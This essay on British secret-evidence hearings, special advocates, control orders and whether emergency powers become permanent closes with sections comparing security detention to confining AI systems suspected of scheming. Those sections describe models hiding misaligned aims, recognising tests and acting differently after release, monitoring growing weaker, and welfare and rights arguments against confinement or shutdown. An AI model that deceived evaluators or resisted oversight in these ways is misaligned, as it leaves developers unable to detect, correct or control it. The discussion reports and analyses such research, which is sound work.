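A judge who reviewed a control order could quash it, but the suspect often did not know what he had to disprove. The House of Lords judgment *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), usually called *AF (No 3)*, describes the case against AE, an Iraqi who had claimed asylum in 2002. The government alleged that he had a "considerable jihadi pedigree" and had taken part in terrorist training before he came to Britain, but it gave no date or place. If AE had been in hospital when he was allegedly at a training camp, he could not have known that his hospital records mattered.

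The details of an allegation can expose a source. If officials tell a suspect that he discussed a bomb in a certain flat on a certain evening, when only three other people were there, he can guess that one of them is an informant or that the flat was bugged. But the same details would let an innocent man prove that he was somewhere else.

### How special advocates work

Britain's system began with Chahal's challenge to his deportation. An advisory panel chaired by an appeal judge reviewed the secret evidence against him. He had no lawyer there and received only an outline of the case, and the Home Secretary could ignore the panel's advice. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights held that the panel was not a court, and pointed to a Canadian procedure in which a security-cleared lawyer questioned the government's witnesses in the suspect's absence.

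The following year Parliament created the special advocate role along with SIAC, the tribunal that later reviewed the Belmarsh detentions. Parliament extended the system to control orders in 2005. TPIM hearings also follow SIAC's model, according to Lexploria, a legal research site.

The Home Secretary gives the suspect the open material and asks the judge for permission to withhold the rest. A government law officer appoints the special advocate, a barrister with security clearance, who meets the suspect and his ordinary lawyers to discuss the open case. The advocate then reads the closed material, and from then on may not communicate with the suspect or his lawyers without permission. The Home Secretary can oppose any request.

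The special advocate can then argue that a document is not sensitive, or that the government could provide a gist, a summary of the allegation without the sensitive details. In *AF (No 3)* the special advocates told the House of Lords that judges did not weigh the harm of disclosure against the suspect's need to defend himself, and that a sensitive document stayed secret even if it helped him. They said that officials could refuse to confirm that they had tapped his telephone even if he already suspected it, because confirmation would strengthen his suspicion, and that judges upheld the vast majority of the government's objections.

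At the hearing, the suspect's own lawyers address the open evidence. He and his lawyers then leave, and the special advocate cross-examines the government's witnesses about the closed evidence. The judge writes an open judgment and a closed one that the suspect never sees.

Duncan Ouseley, a High Court judge who heard several of these cases, thought special advocates could usually test whether evidence was reliable and consistent, and could suggest innocent interpretations of it. But they cannot supply an explanation that only the suspect knows. For example, an advocate who reads that a suspect met an extremist every Friday cannot find out that the man was teaching his children Arabic.

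### MB and the unanswerable case

Officers stopped MB, a British student born in Kuwait, from flying to Syria in March 2005 and to Yemen the next day. The Security Service said it was confident that he meant to go on to Iraq to fight coalition forces. He denied it. The Service's reasons were all in the closed material, and even his special advocate accepted that the government could not safely give him a gist of them.

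In October 2007 five Law Lords decided his case together with that of AF, a British and Libyan national. In the open case, the government alleged that AF had links with extremists, and he had shown innocent links with the people named. Ouseley had found that AF did not know the essence of the case against him, but that the special advocates had given him enough protection.

Lord Bingham thought neither man had received a fair hearing, because someone faced with a bare assertion can only deny it. Lord Hoffmann thought special advocates were a sufficient safeguard in principle. The other three judges expected closed hearings to be fair in most cases and left the decision in each case to the trial judge. They also read an exception into the 2005 Act, so that a judge could refuse to let the Home Secretary withhold material if a fair trial required its disclosure. The Home Secretary would then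 have to disclose the material or stop relying on it, in which case the judge would quash any control order that depended on it.

Lower courts disagreed about what this meant. Some judges concluded that a suspect must always be told the gist of the case. Others thought he could have a fair hearing with almost no information, especially if the closed evidence was so strong that nothing he said could change the outcome. Lord Justice Sedley objected that it is "seductively easy" to find a case unanswerable after hearing only one side.

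### The Strasbourg test

The European Court of Human Rights set a stricter rule in February 2009, in a case brought by eleven of the men detained under Part 4 of the 2001 Act. A detainee must know enough about the allegations to give the special advocate effective instructions. The government may withhold the evidence and its sources, but the hearing is unfair if the open case consists of general assertions and the decision is based "solely or to a decisive degree" on closed material.

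The court applied this test to the nine men who had not left Britain. It found no violation in five cases, because the open material contained details such as meetings with named suspects on specific dates. It ruled in favour of the other four. Two of them knew that the government accused them of raising money for terrorism, and one had seen evidence of large sums passing through his bank account, but the government had withheld the evidence that supposedly linked the money to terrorism. The other two knew little more than that they were accused of belonging to certain extremist groups.

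To see how much the added detail matters, suppose an informant says that a man gave £5,000 to an al-Qaeda courier in a café.

| What the government tells the suspect | What he can answer | What he cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| "You have raised money for terrorism." | He can deny it. He could hand over all his bank records, but he does not know which payment matters. | Any specific claim |
| "In May you withdrew £5,000, which went to al-Qaeda." | He can show where the money came from and perhaps what he spent it on. | The link to al-Qaeda, because he does not know whom he is supposed to have paid |
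| "On 14 May you gave £5,000 for al-Qaeda to this named man, in this café." | He can prove that he was at work that day, or that the man was selling him a car. | Whether his accuser is honest, because he does not know who it is |

If the closed evidence was decisive, the general accusation would fail the Strasbourg test, and the one that mentions only the withdrawal probably would too. The version with the date, place and name would pass, but it is also the most dangerous to disclose, because if only one other person saw the two men together, the suspect would know who informed on him. The government could try to reduce the risk by replacing the date with "mid-May", but the suspect would then need an alibi for a week or more.

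### *AF (No 3)* and the fear of losing strong cases

The Law Lords returned to AF's case in 2009, together with those of AE and of AN, a British man accused in general terms of involvement in planning attacks. In June, all nine ruled for the suspects, several of them mainly because they felt bound by the European ruling. Lord Rodger wrote, "Strasbourg has spoken, the case is closed." The Law Lords required the same minimum disclosure for control orders as for detention, even when the secret evidence seemed overwhelming.

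Lord Hoffmann agreed with "very considerable regret". He thought the European Court was wrong and that its ruling "may well destroy the system of control orders". He accepted that apparently irrefutable evidence sometimes collapses, but said this is rare and no procedure can remove every risk of error without leaving the public exposed. Lord Phillips, who gave the leading judgment, also thought judges could have kept using the more flexible approach without much risk of injustice, because reasonable suspicion is such a low standard that in some cases no explanation could dispel the suspicion. But he noted that a low standard also lets officials act on facts they have misunderstood, and he did not want to rely on a judge to tell those cases from the ones where an explanation would make no difference.

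Phillips's last point answers much of Hoffmann's argument. Lawyers know how often seemingly strong evidence collapses because they have seen trials in which the other side could respond to it. In a closed hearing, the person who could show that the evidence is wrong never hears it, so judges have little chance to find out how common such mistakes are.

Even so, the fear of losing strong cases was realistic. The judge who read the closed file on AN thought it could support a reasonable suspicion, and he ordered more disclosure "with disquiet" because he expected the same problem in many other cases. Lord Brown accepted that it would sometimes be impossible to describe an allegation without revealing its source, and that national security might then have to give way. In *MB*, Lady Hale had been more hopeful, writing that officials elsewhere, when pushed, had found they could disclose more than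 they first thought. In *AF (No 3)*, she admitted she had been "far too sanguine" about how fair a hearing with special advocates could be. She now expected many more cases in which a suspect could not effectively challenge the allegations without further disclosure.

When the cases went back to the lower courts, the Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, dropped the control orders against the three men rather than disclose the required material. In 2010 the Court of Appeal held that the orders should be treated as invalid from the start. A High Court judge also rejected the government's argument that much lighter control orders needed less disclosure.

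Johnson had to weigh the damage from disclosure against the damage from losing the orders. His decision suggests that he did not think the restrictions were worth the loss of the sources. It does not show that the men were harmless, since he could still have them watched. Control orders continued after the judgment. The government had put 38 people under them by June 2009 and added 14 more before the system ended. It may have decided against other orders because of the disclosure rule, but there is no public figure for how many.

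The gist rule does not apply to every secret hearing. Brown distinguished appeals against deportation, which fall outside the Convention's right to a fair trial, so the rule does not protect many of the people who appear before SIAC. In 2011 the Supreme Court also allowed a closed procedure without a guaranteed gist in a Home Office employee's claim over his security clearance. His job was at stake, which is serious but less so than a 16-hour curfew. Employment Cases Update's *Home Office v Tariq* explains that the judges considered special advocates a sufficient safeguard in that case.

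### Canada restores a safeguard it had abandoned

Canada had moved away from the procedure that Britain copied. Its ministers could sign a security certificate declaring a foreigner inadmissible, which could lead to detention and deportation. Such cases used to be investigated by a committee that oversees the intelligence service. When the committee sent the suspect out of the room, its own security-cleared lawyers cross-examined the intelligence witnesses on his behalf and then negotiated a summary of the evidence for him. His own lawyer could return and ask questions based on the summary. Parliament took these cases away from the committee for most foreigners in 1988 and for permanent residents in 2002, leaving a judge to examine the secret evidence alone.

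Adil Charkaoui, a permanent resident, and two recognised refugees challenged this system. In *Charkaoui v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2007), the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously held that it denied them a fair hearing. Chief Justice McLachlin asked, "How can one meet a case one does not know?" A judge in an ordinary Canadian trial relies on the two sides to find the evidence and expose each other's mistakes, while an investigating judge in continental Europe can look for evidence independently. The judge in a certificate case could do neither and had to rely on what ministers supplied. One such judge said the role made him feel "a little bit like a fig leaf".

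The government argued that secrecy left it no choice. The Supreme Court of Canada replied that Canada's old procedure and Britain's special advocates both protected secrets while giving the suspect more help. It cited a SIAC case in which a special advocate's "rigorous cross-examination" had shown that the evidence did not support the government's claims. It also noted a House of Commons committee's criticisms from 2005 that special advocates could not normally take instructions after reading the closed material, lacked the resources of an ordinary legal team and had no power to call witnesses. Later British rules let special advocates call evidence, but finding a useful witness is hard without talking to the suspect.

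The Canadian judges struck down the certificate procedure but delayed the effect for a year and left Parliament to choose a replacement. The procedure would then end even if Parliament did nothing, whereas the Law Lords could only declare the Belmarsh law incompatible with the Convention. Canada's Parliament introduced special advocates in February 2008.

Mohamed Harkat, one of the two refugees, then argued that the new advocates were not enough. *Secrets fair play and fighting blindfolded* (2014), published by the BCCLA, a Canadian civil liberties group, discusses his challenge. The Supreme Court upheld the new system in 2014, but ruled that the suspect must receive a minimum of information about the case. Canadian and European judges therefore largely agreed that an advocate can make up for some secrecy, but only if the suspect knows enough to help the advocate.

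### The Ouseley review

In 2013 the Justice and Security Act extended closed hearings to ordinary civil claims in Britain, such as a former detainee's claim for damages against the intelligence services. The government argued that it otherwise had to settle claims it could not defend in public. The Act required a review after five years, in June 2018, but ministers did not appoint Ouseley, by then retired, to carry it out until February 2021.

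The UK government's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), which Ouseley wrote, covers these civil claims but not SIAC or the other closed procedures. It does not address whether closed hearings are right in principle. Ouseley found that the Act was achieving its aims and that most of the fears Parliament had heard about how it would work had not come true. He also made 20 recommendations, several of them about problems that affect special advocates in other courts.

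The special advocates were unhappy with how the government handled the review. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021) records that they had to respond to an unpublished government submission. Nearly a year after the report came out, UK Human Rights Blog's *The Special Advocate* (2023) criticised the government for still not having replied, even though some recommendations were urgent. The government replied in May 2024, just before a general election. McCullough, who had been one of AN's special advocates in *AF (No 3)*, called the reply underwhelming in *Washed-up* (2024).

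In the UK government's *Closed material procedure* (2024), ministers agreed to propose that special advocates be able to file their own written case on the closed evidence. They also accepted that an advocate should be able to send the suspect's side a message without going to court if the government agrees. Officials had allowed this informally since 2016, and they would still check each message for secrets. Ministers refused to let advocates attend settlement talks, saying the talks deal with open matters and take place outside secure rooms.

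These are useful improvements, but an advocate who wants to ask the suspect about a closed allegation would still need the government's consent or an order from the judge. The reply also did not itself change the court rules, because a separate committee makes them. The government that wrote the reply lost office five weeks later.

### What each safeguard can catch

The table compares the British arrangements with the use of security-cleared lawyers at Guantánamo and with the Israeli practice, in which the judge alone questions the security service.

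| Safeguard | Where | Errors it can catch | Errors it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special advocate with a gist | Control orders after *AF (No 3)*; TPIMs | Contradictions and weak reasoning; mistakes that the suspect can expose with an alibi or an explanation | Mistakes in details that the gist leaves out |
| Special advocate alone | Many control orders before 2009; some deportation appeals | Contradictions, weak reasoning and unnecessary secrecy | A false but consistent story that only the suspect could disprove |
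| Cleared defence counsel | Guantánamo habeas cases | The same flaws, plus conflicts with what the client has already told the lawyer | Mistakes about secret facts that the lawyer may not discuss with the client; flaws in documents that only the judge sees |
| Judge alone | Israel; Canadian certificates before 2008 | A lack of evidence on an important point; contradictions within the file | Anything missing from the file, and arguments that nobody is there to make |

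Cleared counsel have a clear advantage over special advocates because they can keep meeting their client after reading the secret file. Governments worry that such a lawyer might accidentally reveal secret information. Defence lawyers in Canada's trial over the 1985 Air India bombing reviewed withheld material after promising not to reveal it even to their clients. The Supreme Court of Canada cited this as a sign that less restrictive solutions were possible, but doubted that the arrangement would work for a wide variety of lawyers across many cases. A country could also give the suspect both a gist and his own cleared lawyer.

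A malicious informant could defeat any of these safeguards. The suspect may be the only person who knows that a former business partner hates him, but the informant's name is what the government most wants to hide. In *AF (No 3)* Brown noted that European law does not normally allow a criminal conviction based mainly on anonymous statements. A control order could be based mainly on them, provided the suspect knew the substance of the accusation.

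## Whether emergency powers become permanent

Closed hearings with special advocates spread from a few deportation cases to control orders and then to ordinary civil claims. Many critics of security powers would expect this, because they think governments obtain exceptional powers in a crisis, keep them when it ends and find new uses for them.

### The ratchet claim

Two months after the September 11 attacks, the economists Hanke and Higgs (2001) argued in *Wake Up to the Law of the Ratchet* that governments pass laws, set up agencies and enlarge budgets during wars and depressions, and that many of these changes become permanent. They compared this to a ratchet, a toothed wheel with a catch that stops it from turning back.

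To state the claim precisely for security powers, let B be the extent of a power before a crisis, C its extent at the height of the crisis, and A its extent afterwards. A ratchet means that:

B < A ≤ C

After a crisis, the power falls only part of the way back to its earlier level, or not at all, and the next crisis starts from the level that remains. Anyone who blames the crisis for that level must also show that it is higher than it would have been without a crisis.

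Whether an emergency power looks permanent can depend on the starting year. In 2000 British police could hold a terrorism suspect for up to seven days before charging him. Parliament raised the limit to 14 days in 2003 and to 28 in 2006. In January 2011 it went back to 14, which was the same as in 2005 but twice the limit in 2000.

The claim that emergency powers become permanent can mean that a measure remains law after the crisis, that officials apply the power to new groups of people, or that they use it more often. A government can keep a law for decades and hardly use it, so each version of the claim needs its own evidence.

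### How an exception becomes normal

In *Chaos and Rules*, the legal scholar Gross (2003) argues that the public accepts harsh measures because it expects them to end with the emergency, apply only in one region, or affect only terrorists. He thinks such limits tend to break down.

One of his main examples is the right to silence. In 1988 the British government changed the law in Northern Ireland so that courts could hold a suspect's silence against him. Ministers said the target was terrorism, but the change covered every criminal suspect there. In 1994 Parliament copied it almost word for word for England and Wales. Many opponents of the 1994 law had not objected in 1988, which made it harder for them to argue that the right was essential.

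Gross compares emergency powers to a medicine that patients need in ever larger doses. In each new crisis, officials start from the measures they took in the last one, which no longer seem drastic. They also get used to the convenience of these powers. Israeli governments rarely used their power to issue emergency regulations between the 1950s and the early 1970s. From 1974 they used it almost routinely in labour disputes and monetary matters, sometimes when nothing was urgent.

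Politicians who oppose emergency powers can come to accept them. In 1951 Menachem Begin, then leader of the opposition, called the emergency regulations that Israel had inherited from Britain tyrannical and immoral. When his own government introduced the 1979 detention law, it said that Israel could not give up special measures. But the law was partly an improvement, because it required judges to review each detention.

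Gross would rather have no emergency statute. Under his proposal, officials who think they must break the law to prevent a disaster should do so openly, and the public should then decide whether to excuse or punish them. The next government would inherit no emergency statute, and officials may hesitate to break the law because they cannot count on being forgiven. However, a frightened public might forgive almost anything done to unpopular suspects.

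These examples show that emergency powers can last and spread, but not how often they do, because Gross chose them to illustrate the problem.

### Is there a mechanism?

In *Accommodating emergencies*, the American law professors Adrian Vermeule and Eric Posner argue that no one has shown what mechanism would make emergency powers ratchet upward. A legislature that can pass a law can also repeal it, so the ratchet theory has to explain why power rises easily but does not fall, and why people keep agreeing to "temporary" powers if these always become permanent. They think that technology and population change explain the long growth of executive power better than repeated emergencies do, and they note that individual rights may have grown as well. In *Emergencies and political change*, they add that lasting change can be good, because a crisis may free a country from outdated arrangements.

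The essay *Delegation Running Ratchet* describes why Congress may struggle to take back powers it gives the President. During a Supreme Court hearing on President Trump's tariffs, Justices Gorsuch and Barrett pointed out that Congress can grant a power by a bare majority but probably needs a supermajority to revoke it, because most presidents would veto the repeal. If every member votes, granting a power takes 218 representatives and 51 senators, while revoking it over a veto takes 290 and 67. Congress did repeal its 1991 and 2002 authorisations for war with Iraq in December 2025, but the President was willing to sign the repeal. The 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force remains in force.

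Congress tried to prevent this problem with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which let the two houses end a declared emergency without the President's signature. According to Pacific Legal Foundation's *Our national non-emergencies, or A Panegyric to Orwell*, a 1983 Supreme Court ruling removed that check. But Foundation for American Innovation's *Dead Letter, Live Practice* (2025) points out that Congress had failed to use the check effectively even while it had it, so its loss cannot fully explain why emergencies persist. By 2020 the United States had been in at least one declared emergency for forty years, according to *Manufactured Emergencies* (2020), though most of these declarations concerned economic sanctions rather than detention.

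Fear of blame may also help make emergency powers permanent. It gives officials a reason to detain too many people, and it may make legislators reluctant to end a power, even in Britain, where a government with a majority can repeal any law it chooses.

Vermeule (2008), in *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7*, argues that legislatures are less compliant than critics suppose. The White House's draft of the Authorization for Use of Military Force would have let the President use force "to deter and pre-empt any future acts of terrorism or aggression". Congress limited this power to those behind the September 11 attacks and those who had harboured them. The Bush administration also asked for power to detain any foreigner indefinitely on national security grounds, without judicial review. In the Patriot Act of 2001, Congress allowed seven days' detention and guaranteed review by a judge.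 In November 2005, four months after the London bombings, the House of Commons refused to let police hold suspects for 90 days before charge.

Vermeule concedes that in some of these requests the executive asked for more than it expected to get. His evidence still counts against the idea that frightened legislators give the executive whatever it wants. But it has little bearing on the ratchet, which concerns what happens to a power after it is granted. He himself notes that Congress made most of the Patriot Act's temporary provisions permanent.

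### Rising majorities and the role of judges

In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) accepts that a government may need to detain people briefly on weak evidence after a major attack, to prevent a second strike and calm the public. To keep this power from becoming permanent, he would make each renewal harder than the last.

| Period | Support needed |
|---|---|
| The first week, or two weeks if the legislature is not sitting | None; the executive acts alone |
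| The next two or three months | A simple majority |
| The next two months | 60% |
| The next two months | 70% |
| Every two months after that | 80% |

Under Ackerman's proposal, just over a fifth of the legislators could end the emergency after about seven months. He expects that politicians who have voted for it once or twice will find it easier to vote against extending it again. He would also give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with access to every document, because an executive that needs opposition votes would otherwise be tempted to hide its mistakes. He takes some encouragement from the Roman Republic, which over three centuries appointed about 90 dictators for terms of at most six months, none of whom overstayed.

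In December 2005 the House of Representatives voted by 251 to 174 to renew the Patriot Act's expiring provisions. That 59% majority would have fallen short of even the 60% step in Ackerman's rule. But the rule applies only to declared emergencies, and most of the powers in Britain and the United States come from ordinary statutes. A government with a simple majority could avoid the rule by putting the same powers in an ordinary law. Ackerman also admits that the United States is very unlikely to add the rule to its Constitution, so he suggests a statute instead, which a later Congress could change.

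In *The Constitution of Law*, Dyzenhaus also objects that Ackerman relies on judges to stand up to a president who ignores the voting rule. Ackerman himself gives judges only a small role in checking detention because they have so often deferred to governments in emergencies.

Dyzenhaus distinguishes rule by law, in which officials need only a statute that permits what they do, from the rule of law, in which they must also respect principles such as a fair hearing. He calls a situation with no legal control a black hole, and one with legal procedures too weak to constrain the government much a grey hole. He considers grey holes potentially more harmful, because the procedure makes unchecked power look lawful. The Combatant Status Review Tribunals at Guantánamo, where detainees had to rebut evidence they could not see, fit his description of a grey hole well.

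South Africa under apartheid shows that a renewal requirement may do little to limit detention powers if the government controls renewal. A 1963 law let police hold people for interrogation for up to 90 days at a time. After the first year the law had to be renewed annually, but the State President, rather than Parliament, made that decision. The country's highest court refused to order that a detainee, Albie Sachs, be given books and writing materials, reasoning that the law was meant to put psychological pressure on detainees to talk. Later laws allowed indefinite detention.

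In *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (2009), Vermeule argues that legal black holes, where the law does not constrain the executive, and grey holes, where its constraints are too weak to matter, are inevitable. He considers trying to eliminate them utopian. He may be right that some will always remain, but judges can narrow particular ones. *Boumediene*, the Belmarsh judgment and *AF (No 3)* each gave suspects more protection in court than they had before.

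### Laws that stayed in force

Israel has been in a declared state of emergency since May 1948. Since the 1990s the Knesset has had to renew the declaration at least once a year, and it has kept doing so. The 1979 detention law and other laws depend on the declaration, so even members who thought the emergency was over would have a reason to renew it if they wanted to keep the powers those laws grant.

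The French government declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and Parliament extended it six times. Just before it expired in 2017, Parliament put several of its measures into ordinary law. *Permanent Emergency* lists warrantless restrictions on movement, the closure of places of worship, and security perimeters. Some were temporary until Parliament made them permanent in 2021. The article also finds that French administrative judges often reviewed such measures less strictly than their highest court required.

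French powers to confine suspects shrank after the emergency but remained much greater than before it. During the emergency, officials could confine someone to a house for up to 12 hours a day. Under the later law, they may not confine a suspect to an area smaller than a municipality, and the restrictions can last no more than a year in total.

Britain followed a similar course, replacing Part 4 detention with control orders and then with TPIMs. Each replacement was milder at first, but the government never went back to relying only on criminal law, immigration powers and surveillance.

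Emergency powers often become permanent, but some disappear. In 1950 Congress authorised the government to detain people during an "internal security emergency" if it had reasonable grounds to think they would probably commit espionage or sabotage. No president used the power, and Congress repealed it in 1971. Ackerman points out that presidents never treated American communists as enemy combatants, even though the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons.

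### Powers that spread to new groups

The National Security Act 2023 extended TPIM-style restrictions beyond terrorism. It created State Threats Prevention and Investigation Measures, which copy the TPIM rules, for people involved in hostile activity on behalf of a foreign power. But the government did not impose any between December 2023, when the power began, and March 2026, according to the Home Office's *State Threat Prevention and Investigation Measures* (2026).

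The government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a new power for police to ask a court for a youth diversion order against someone aged 21 or under. The court must find on the balance of probabilities that the person has committed a terrorism-related offence or behaved in a way likely to facilitate one. It must also consider the order necessary and proportionate to protect the public from terrorism or serious harm. Breaching an order is a crime, though prosecution is supposed to be a last resort.

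These orders allow preventive restrictions on more young people, but they have stronger safeguards than TPIMs. A court decides instead of a minister, and the standard of proof is higher. The government also had a new reason to act, since young people's share of the Security Service's casework rose from 13% to 20% in a year.

The effect of these orders will depend on whom the police choose for them. The factsheet describes a 17-year-old who received 19 months in custody after an investigation that began with racist graffiti, and suggests that an order might have been an alternative to prosecution. An order would have been milder than custody for him, but it would be an additional restriction for a teenager whom prosecutors would never have charged.

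French officials used the 2015 state of emergency to put 24 climate activists under house arrest before the United Nations climate conference in Paris that November. The activists had nothing to do with the attacks that prompted the emergency. The house arrests are clearer evidence than the British measures that emergency powers can spread to new purposes, because nobody had proposed the emergency as a way to control environmental protest.

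In February 2025 the Trump administration began flying migrants from the United States to Guantánamo, and it put some in a prison building that had held terrorism suspects. Osman (2026) reports in *Guantánamo Is a Linchpin at the Intersection of ICE* that it sent 12 Somali men there in August 2026, several of them from Minnesota. Legal experts in Law360's *9/11 Guantánamo Detentions Mirror Mass Deportation Agenda* trace this policy to the legal structures and rhetoric that allowed the detention of terrorism suspects.

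Guantánamo's earlier history weakens the link between the detention of terrorism suspects there and the recent detention of migrants. The United States held thousands of Haitian asylum seekers at the base after a coup in 1991, and tens of thousands of Cubans later that decade. It holds the recent arrivals under immigration law, not the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF). The government has reused the buildings and again benefited from the base's remote location, but it already had a place to hold migrants there before September 2001. The newer practice is taking people there from American soil as well as from boats at sea.

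### How much governments use the powers

Governments can use emergency powers less over time even when the powers remain available. The 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force still authorises detention as it did when Guantánamo was full, but successive administrations chose to release most of the men, and only 15 remain. In Britain, the government restricted fewer people each year under Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures than under the control orders they replaced.

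The number of administrative detainees held by Israel fell by more than 99% between November 1989 and December 2000, although the law still allowed detention without limit, then rose again during the second Palestinian uprising. Recent totals are far above the earlier peaks, which could mean that each major conflict now starts from a greater willingness to detain. But the war that began in October 2023 was also far deadlier than the earlier uprisings, which could also explain the increase, and the figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

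The evidence best supports the claim that detention laws stay on the books, usually in a reduced form. It is mixed on whether they spread to new groups, since some extensions had new reasons behind them and one, in Britain, has not been used. Use has not kept growing at Guantánamo or in Britain, and it is uncertain whether it has in Israel. Even a little-used law can matter a great deal. Israel went from 12 administrative detainees in December 2000 to more than 900 two years later without needing a new detention power, so neither the public nor the Knesset had to debate one first.

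### What sunset clauses have achieved

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Gross doubted in 2003 that the Patriot Act's sunset clauses would make much difference. Legislators in Britain and France have rarely refused to renew such laws, and by that measure the record supports him.

| Power | Renewals | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Part 4 detention, Britain | 2 (2003 and 2004) | Ministers replaced it after the Belmarsh judgment |
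| Control orders, Britain | 6 (every year from 2006 to 2011) | A new government replaced them with TPIMs |
| 28-day detention before charge, Britain | 4 (2007 to 2010) | The government let it lapse in January 2011 |
| TPIMs, Britain | 2 (2016 and 2021) | The power continued |
| State of emergency, France | 6 (2015 to 2017) | Parliament moved several measures into ordinary law |

Legislators approved all 20 renewals but were more willing to refuse an increase. In 2005 the House of Commons rejected a proposal to allow 90 days of detention before charge, and in 2008 the House of Lords rejected a proposal for 42 days, but Parliament kept renewing the 28-day limit. This fits the explanation that legislators fear blame, since refusing a renewal, unlike refusing an increase, takes away a power the police already have.

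Counting failed renewals somewhat understates the effect of sunset clauses, because a government is unlikely to ask for a renewal it expects to lose. After the Belmarsh judgment, ministers replaced Part 4 rather than ask for another renewal. In 2010 the new coalition government asked for only six more months of 28-day detention, then let it lapse. Nobody had been held for more than 14 days before charge since 2007, so the police lost little by giving up the longer limit. In both cases the expiry date helped end the power because something else had already weakened support for it.

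The US Congress let the last temporary provisions of the Patriot Act, which covered surveillance, lapse in March 2020 after the two houses failed to agree on a renewal. Investigators could still use the powers in cases that had already begun. Before an earlier deadline, newspapers and Senate leaders had treated even a brief lapse as dangerous. The Cato Institute's *Manufactured Panic over Patriot Act* argued that a gap of a few weeks would have no significant effect, partly because of the exception for existing cases. A deadline can thus help a government by making a lapse seem like an emergency.

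When an emergency law has an expiry date, its supporters must win a vote to keep it. Otherwise it stays in force until opponents win a vote to repeal it, and in the United States they may also have to override a veto. The AUMF has no expiry date, so when American troops left Afghanistan in 2021, the President did not have to ask Congress to let the military keep holding men at Guantánamo.

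## Comparisons with confining AI systems suspected of scheming

AI developers also have to make decisions about a danger they cannot confirm. They test a new model before releasing it, but a model that passes may be safe, or it may be scheming, which means hiding aims that conflict with its developers' and behaving well while they are watching. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* describes scheming as knowingly and deceptively pursuing an objective misaligned with the developer's, and warns that it could be very hard to detect.

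A board reviewing a detainee sees him only in prison, where he knows that officials are judging him. Tests of AI systems have a similar weakness. Apollo Research (2026), which runs such tests, warns that a system able to deceive and to recognise when it is being tested could appear benign during tests and act differently after release. In both cases, good behaviour under observation is weak evidence of safety.

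Fear of blame pushes officials to detain too many people, whereas an AI company earns money by releasing a model and so has a reason to release it too readily.

### Could confinement wrong an AI system?

Researchers on AI welfare study whether AI systems could have interests, and how people should treat them if they do. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims argued in 2025 that AI safety and AI welfare may be in tension. Confinement, surveillance, modification and shutdown are standard tools for overseeing AI. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) credits Long and colleagues with identifying all four as prima facie harms, which would need justification.

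Many safety tests deceive a model about its situation, which *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) gives as another example of the tension. The paper still argues that safety researchers should study welfare-like states because these matter for safety, even while the question of consciousness remains open. *AI Welfare Risks* argues that restrictions on behaviour could harm near-future systems, but finds only a partial tension between welfare and safety.

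Harming a system is different from wronging it. Quarantine harms an infected traveller but does not wrong them if the danger is real and the confinement lasts no longer than necessary. The welfare arguments therefore support requiring good reasons and a fair procedure more than they support banning confinement.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from the danger to humans. They expect advanced AI systems to pursue goals that people do not want, creating a conflict that could become violent. In an earlier draft, they model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does. They argue there that rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries could change this by making cooperation worthwhile. They expect a right not to be needlessly harmed to have little effect. A ban on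 needless confinement would be such a right, so on this view it might be fair to AI systems without making people much safer.

### Quarantine as a model

Alexander and Simon (2026) draw a direct comparison with human detention in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*. They are answering critics, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who fear that legal rights for AI would prevent people from shutting down a dangerous system. Their argument concerns hypothetical future systems that meet the criteria for legal personhood, and they do not think current ones do.

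They distinguish an off-switch, which suspends a system but saves its data, from a kill switch, which deletes it. Deletion would violate what they call the right to continuity of existence. Suspension would infringe only the system's liberty, and the law already lets governments restrict people's liberty through quarantine, psychiatric commitment and pre-trial detention. They add that suspension harms the system less than prison harms a person, because a prisoner experiences the confinement and loses that part of their life.

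Under the proposal, a specialised AI without legal personhood would monitor other AI systems and suspend any that met published risk indicators. A board of humans and AI persons would then decide whether to restore the suspended system or keep it inactive. Because the system would be unconscious, an agent it had chosen in advance could represent it. The board's decision would be temporary and open to appeal.

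Quarantine is an attractive model partly because doctors can usually test for an infection. No comparable test exists for scheming, so confining an AI suspected of it is closer to security detention, where the state acts on a disputed judgment about hidden intentions. Alexander and Simon mention *Hamdi* only in a footnote, as a rejection of the old idea that supposed enemies of the state have no right to due process. But *Hamdi* also allowed hearsay and a presumption in favour of the government's evidence. A right to due process would therefore leave open what the monitoring AI had to prove and how the agent could challenge it.

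### What METR and the AI Security Institute found

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an independent evaluator, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

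The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. A Chinese news report, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), says that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide.

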